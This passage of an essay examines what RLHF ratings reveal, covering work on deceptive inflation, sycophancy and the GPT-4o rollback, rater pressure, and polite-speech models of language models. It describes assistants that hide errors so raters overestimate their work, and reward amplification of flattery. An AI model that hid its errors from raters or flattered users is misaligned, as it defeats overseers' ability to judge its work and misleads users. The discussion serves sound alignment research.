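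In the first failure, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*, the assistant gets a better rating by making the rater overestimate its work. In the second, which they call *overjustification*, the assistant sacrifices real value to stop her underestimating its work. They prove that if each event always produces the same observation, and training favours a worse policy over the best one, the favoured policy must involve at least one of these failures.

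Engineers could instead model what the rater saw and believed. Lang and colleagues prove that even if this model is exactly right, her ratings determine the true total reward only up to a constant and an *ambiguity*. The ambiguity is the set of all changes to the rewards that leave her expected value the same for everything she could observe. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was ready to hide an error. If she thinks the two cases are equally likely, her ratings fit a value of 11 for each, but they also fit 1 for the assistant that wasn't ready to hide an error and 21 for the one that was. An assistant trained on the second pair of values would still learn to suppress errors.

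In other situations the ambiguity disappears, and small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards. Lang and colleagues tested four cases with simulated raters. Ordinary training never produced the best policy. Training that modelled the raters' limited view produced it in three cases, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck.

Real raters are harder to model because they don't form beliefs about every event behind a log of thousands of lines. Engineers would have to find out what raters do believe. Alternatively, they could pay a few people to inspect everything and combine those expensive ratings with cheaper ones.

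### Flattery and agreement

Raters may also prefer answers that agree with them, which encourages *sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma and colleagues studied HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic, and found that people tended to prefer answers matching their own beliefs. Cheng and colleagues later found more sycophancy in preferred answers than in rejected ones across four datasets, but the differences were small.

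*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which describes both results, reexamined the question in three datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common. The largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate, and a rater who prefers agreement when she is right isn't rewarding flattery.

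Even a small bias can have a large effect after training. Suppose an assistant can either agree or disagree with a user, and at first does each half the time. Raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time, so the reward model scores it 0.5 higher. In the standard form of the training,

new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(score gap / strength of the penalty for change)

With a penalty strength of 0.25, the odds of agreement rise from 1 to about 7.4, so the assistant agrees 88% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this kind of amplification. It notes that earlier evidence was mostly observational and could not separate the effect of the learned reward from the effect of optimisation. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the direction of the change depends on whether the answers the assistant already gives tend to score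 higher when they endorse the user's view.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew the update after users complained that it was fawning. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that its combined changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. The update also changed other things, including how ChatGPT used its memory of users, so we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

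According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had noticed that the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead with the full release because users who tried it beforehand rated it well. Those trials were a poor check because they relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that the model had been trained to earn. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

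None of this shows what an individual rater wants. If the shopkeeper believes her plan covers the rent, she may prefer the praise because she thinks it is accurate. A researcher could test this by showing her the same two answers about a stranger's plan with the same budget. If she still preferred the praise, she would probably be mistaken about the rent. If she chose the other answer, she probably liked being praised.

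### Whose judgement a rating expresses

Raters who work for a company are also trying to do what it asks. When OpenAI's researchers trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, they wrote instructions for the raters and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They wrote in 2022 that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". When hiring raters, they tended to reject candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) classifies this as the *extension* model, in which raters extend the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers could rate themselves.

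A rater who often agrees with the researchers may share their views or may have learned what they want to hear. Screening raters by this agreement can't distinguish the two, and it removes some people whose disagreement would have been informative. Agreement among raters is no better as a check, because shared working conditions can bias many of them in the same direction, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes.

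Knowing what the ratings are for can also change them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites research in which people who believed their responses would shape a learning system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it norms they thought it should have. A rater who enjoys a cruel joke might mark it down for this reason. The paper also shows that the design of the rating interface can affect which formal model of preference fits people's answers.

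Some ratings may not express any settled view. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that raters' inconsistency in two datasets leaned systematically in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

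Those figures show that the choice of raters matters a great deal, but they don't measure social pressure. A rater who always gives the answer her employer expects will be consistent, and an inconsistent rater may have a real but finely balanced opinion. Researchers could measure the pressure by randomly assigning raters to work with or without the employer's instructions, and by promising some of them that nobody would link their names to their answers. Raters promised anonymity might also be less careful, however.

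### What "not terrible" means

People face a similar conflict between honesty and kindness in conversation. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, model a speaker, Ann, whom Bob has asked about his poem. She thinks it deserves between zero and three hearts, and chooses among "terrible", "bad", "good", "amazing" and their negations. Her choice depends on

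utility = a · truth + b · kindness + c · appearance − cost of extra words

where a, b and c are the weights she gives to three goals. *Truth* is the logarithm of the probability that Bob will infer her real opinion. *Kindness* is the number of hearts he will expect from her words. *Appearance* is the logarithm of the probability that he will think she has the balance of honesty and kindness she wants to project. She chooses among the phrases as a Boltzmann-rational agent would.

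Suppose Ann says Bob's poem was "not terrible". To work out what she thinks of it, Bob first considers a simpler version of Ann who weighs only truth and kindness. The table uses the word meanings and settings from *Social reasoning about social reasoning*, an online textbook chapter, and assumes that Bob began with no idea how good his poem was. Percentages are rounded.

| What Bob assumes about Ann | 0 hearts | 1 heart | 2 hearts | 3 hearts |
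|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: he takes her words literally | 11% | 22% | 30% | 38% |
| She cares only about truth | 0% | 23% | 64% | 13% |
| She weighs truth and kindness equally | 19% | 70% | 10% | 2% |

If Ann only wants to be truthful, she would call a one-heart poem "bad" about three quarters of the time, so if she says "not terrible" she probably means two hearts. If she also wants to be kind, she would call a two-heart poem "good" about 80% of the time and use "not terrible" mostly for a one-heart poem, because "bad" would hurt and "good" would mislead.

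Bob can infer Ann's motive and opinion together. If he starts out thinking she is equally likely to be truthful or to be balancing truth with kindness, hearing "not terrible" makes him 85% sure that she is balancing the two. His overall probability for one heart is then 63%. He can mostly rule out that she cares only about kindness, because then she would have said "amazing".

Yoon and colleagues tested the full model on 202 people. Each scenario of this kind stated how many hearts Ann would give and whether she wanted to be informative, kind or both, and participants chose what she would say. As predicted, they chose more negations for bad work when she wanted to be both informative and kind. The full model explained 97% of the variation in their choices. A version without kindness explained 96%, but a comparison that penalises flexible models favoured the full one by more than 50,000 to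 one.

When the researchers fitted the weights, appearance had the largest weight whatever Ann's stated goal: 0.62 when she wanted to be informative, 0.44 when she wanted to be kind and 0.54 when she wanted to be both. People apparently expect a speaker to care a lot about how she comes across, even when nobody mentions it.

The researchers could fit these weights because they had told participants Ann's real opinion. An analyst who has only her words can explain them by a good opinion and little kindness, or by a worse opinion and more kindness. A company could tell these explanations apart by having raters judge some answers whose faults it already knew, and estimating from those how much they soften their criticism. Shah and colleagues did something similar when they gave a network the true rewards for some grids. The company's estimate would hold for the other answers only if the raters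 were equally polite about them.

### The polite-speech test on language models

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, gave language models similar scenarios, with one to five stars instead of hearts. They estimated the same weights from the models' choices, along with the balance the speaker projects, from 0 (pure kindness) to 1 (pure informativeness). In models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, a small budget for step-by-step reasoning shifted the projected balance 0.23 towards informativeness, and a medium budget shifted it by about as much.

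Instructions to be informative, kind or both changed the models' choices in the expected directions, but by more than they changed people's. When the researchers told a model to make someone feel good, it put high weight on appearance and projected kindness but low weight on truth and kindness itself. They had predicted this pattern for sycophancy, but their instructions had asked for it, and they suggest checking whether it also appears in models deliberately trained to be sycophantic.

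They also followed two smaller models, Qwen and Llama, through training on two sets of comparisons. HH-RLHF increased the weight the models gave to kindness, and UltraFeedback, a synthetic set designed partly to reward truthfulness, increased the weight they gave to truth. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. But the differences between Qwen and Llama persisted, and the starting model seemed to matter more than the comparisons. An analyst therefore can't infer raters' preferences directly from the behaviour of an assistant trained on their comparisons.

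The weights describe patterns in multiple-choice answers, and Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that goals that explain human speech may not best describe a language model. They also had trouble extending the method to free conversation, where a speaker can say "the second verse was lovely" without mentioning the first.

### Whether ratings should count as values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even a sincere, well-informed rating does not record what someone values. Raters usually answer a narrow question, such as how well an answer follows instructions. They judge whether the answer is good of its kind, not what would be good for them overall. Preferences also come from deeper reasons and values, which people may not be able to put on one scale. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and security without political freedom may prefer neither, yet not find them equally good.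 A reward function cannot represent this because it must score one option higher or both the same.

In one example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy an assistant that could generate copyrighted stories. Their enjoyment doesn't settle whether the assistant should do it. The researchers therefore want AI systems to follow standards that suit their roles and that the people affected would negotiate. A general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant, which includes respecting a user's autonomy and refusing to harm others.

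On this view, companies already use ratings to teach standards such as harmlessness, even when they call those ratings preferences. A rater who sets aside her own taste to apply the instructions is doing her job properly. Screening raters for agreement also makes more sense if the people who wrote the standard had the authority to set it.

The best reply is that changing the target does not remove the problem of inference. Engineers would still need people's judgements to teach a standard, and those judgements can go wrong in the same ways. Someone who misses a hidden error will rate a dishonest assistant as honest. Negotiated standards have a similar problem, because people may publicly endorse a rule they privately dislike. Where real agreement is impractical, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the norms people would agree to, but finding those requires inferring what people want.

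Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept part of this reply. They think reward functions can be adequate for narrow tasks, and that an assistant must still learn each user's preferences to help them. They also acknowledge that many social norms are oppressive. Their argument is most convincing as a warning about which question raters are answering, and less convincing as a way to avoid relying on what people say.

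They also propose assuming *resource rationality*, which could help with the inference. This assumption treats many mistakes as the result of using limited time and attention sensibly, so an analyst should give more weight to choices that people made after longer thought. It also makes it implausible that the data come from a person who always seeks what she likes least. The assumption is less useful against social pressure, because a rater who takes longer may be thinking about the answer's quality or about what her employer would like her to say.
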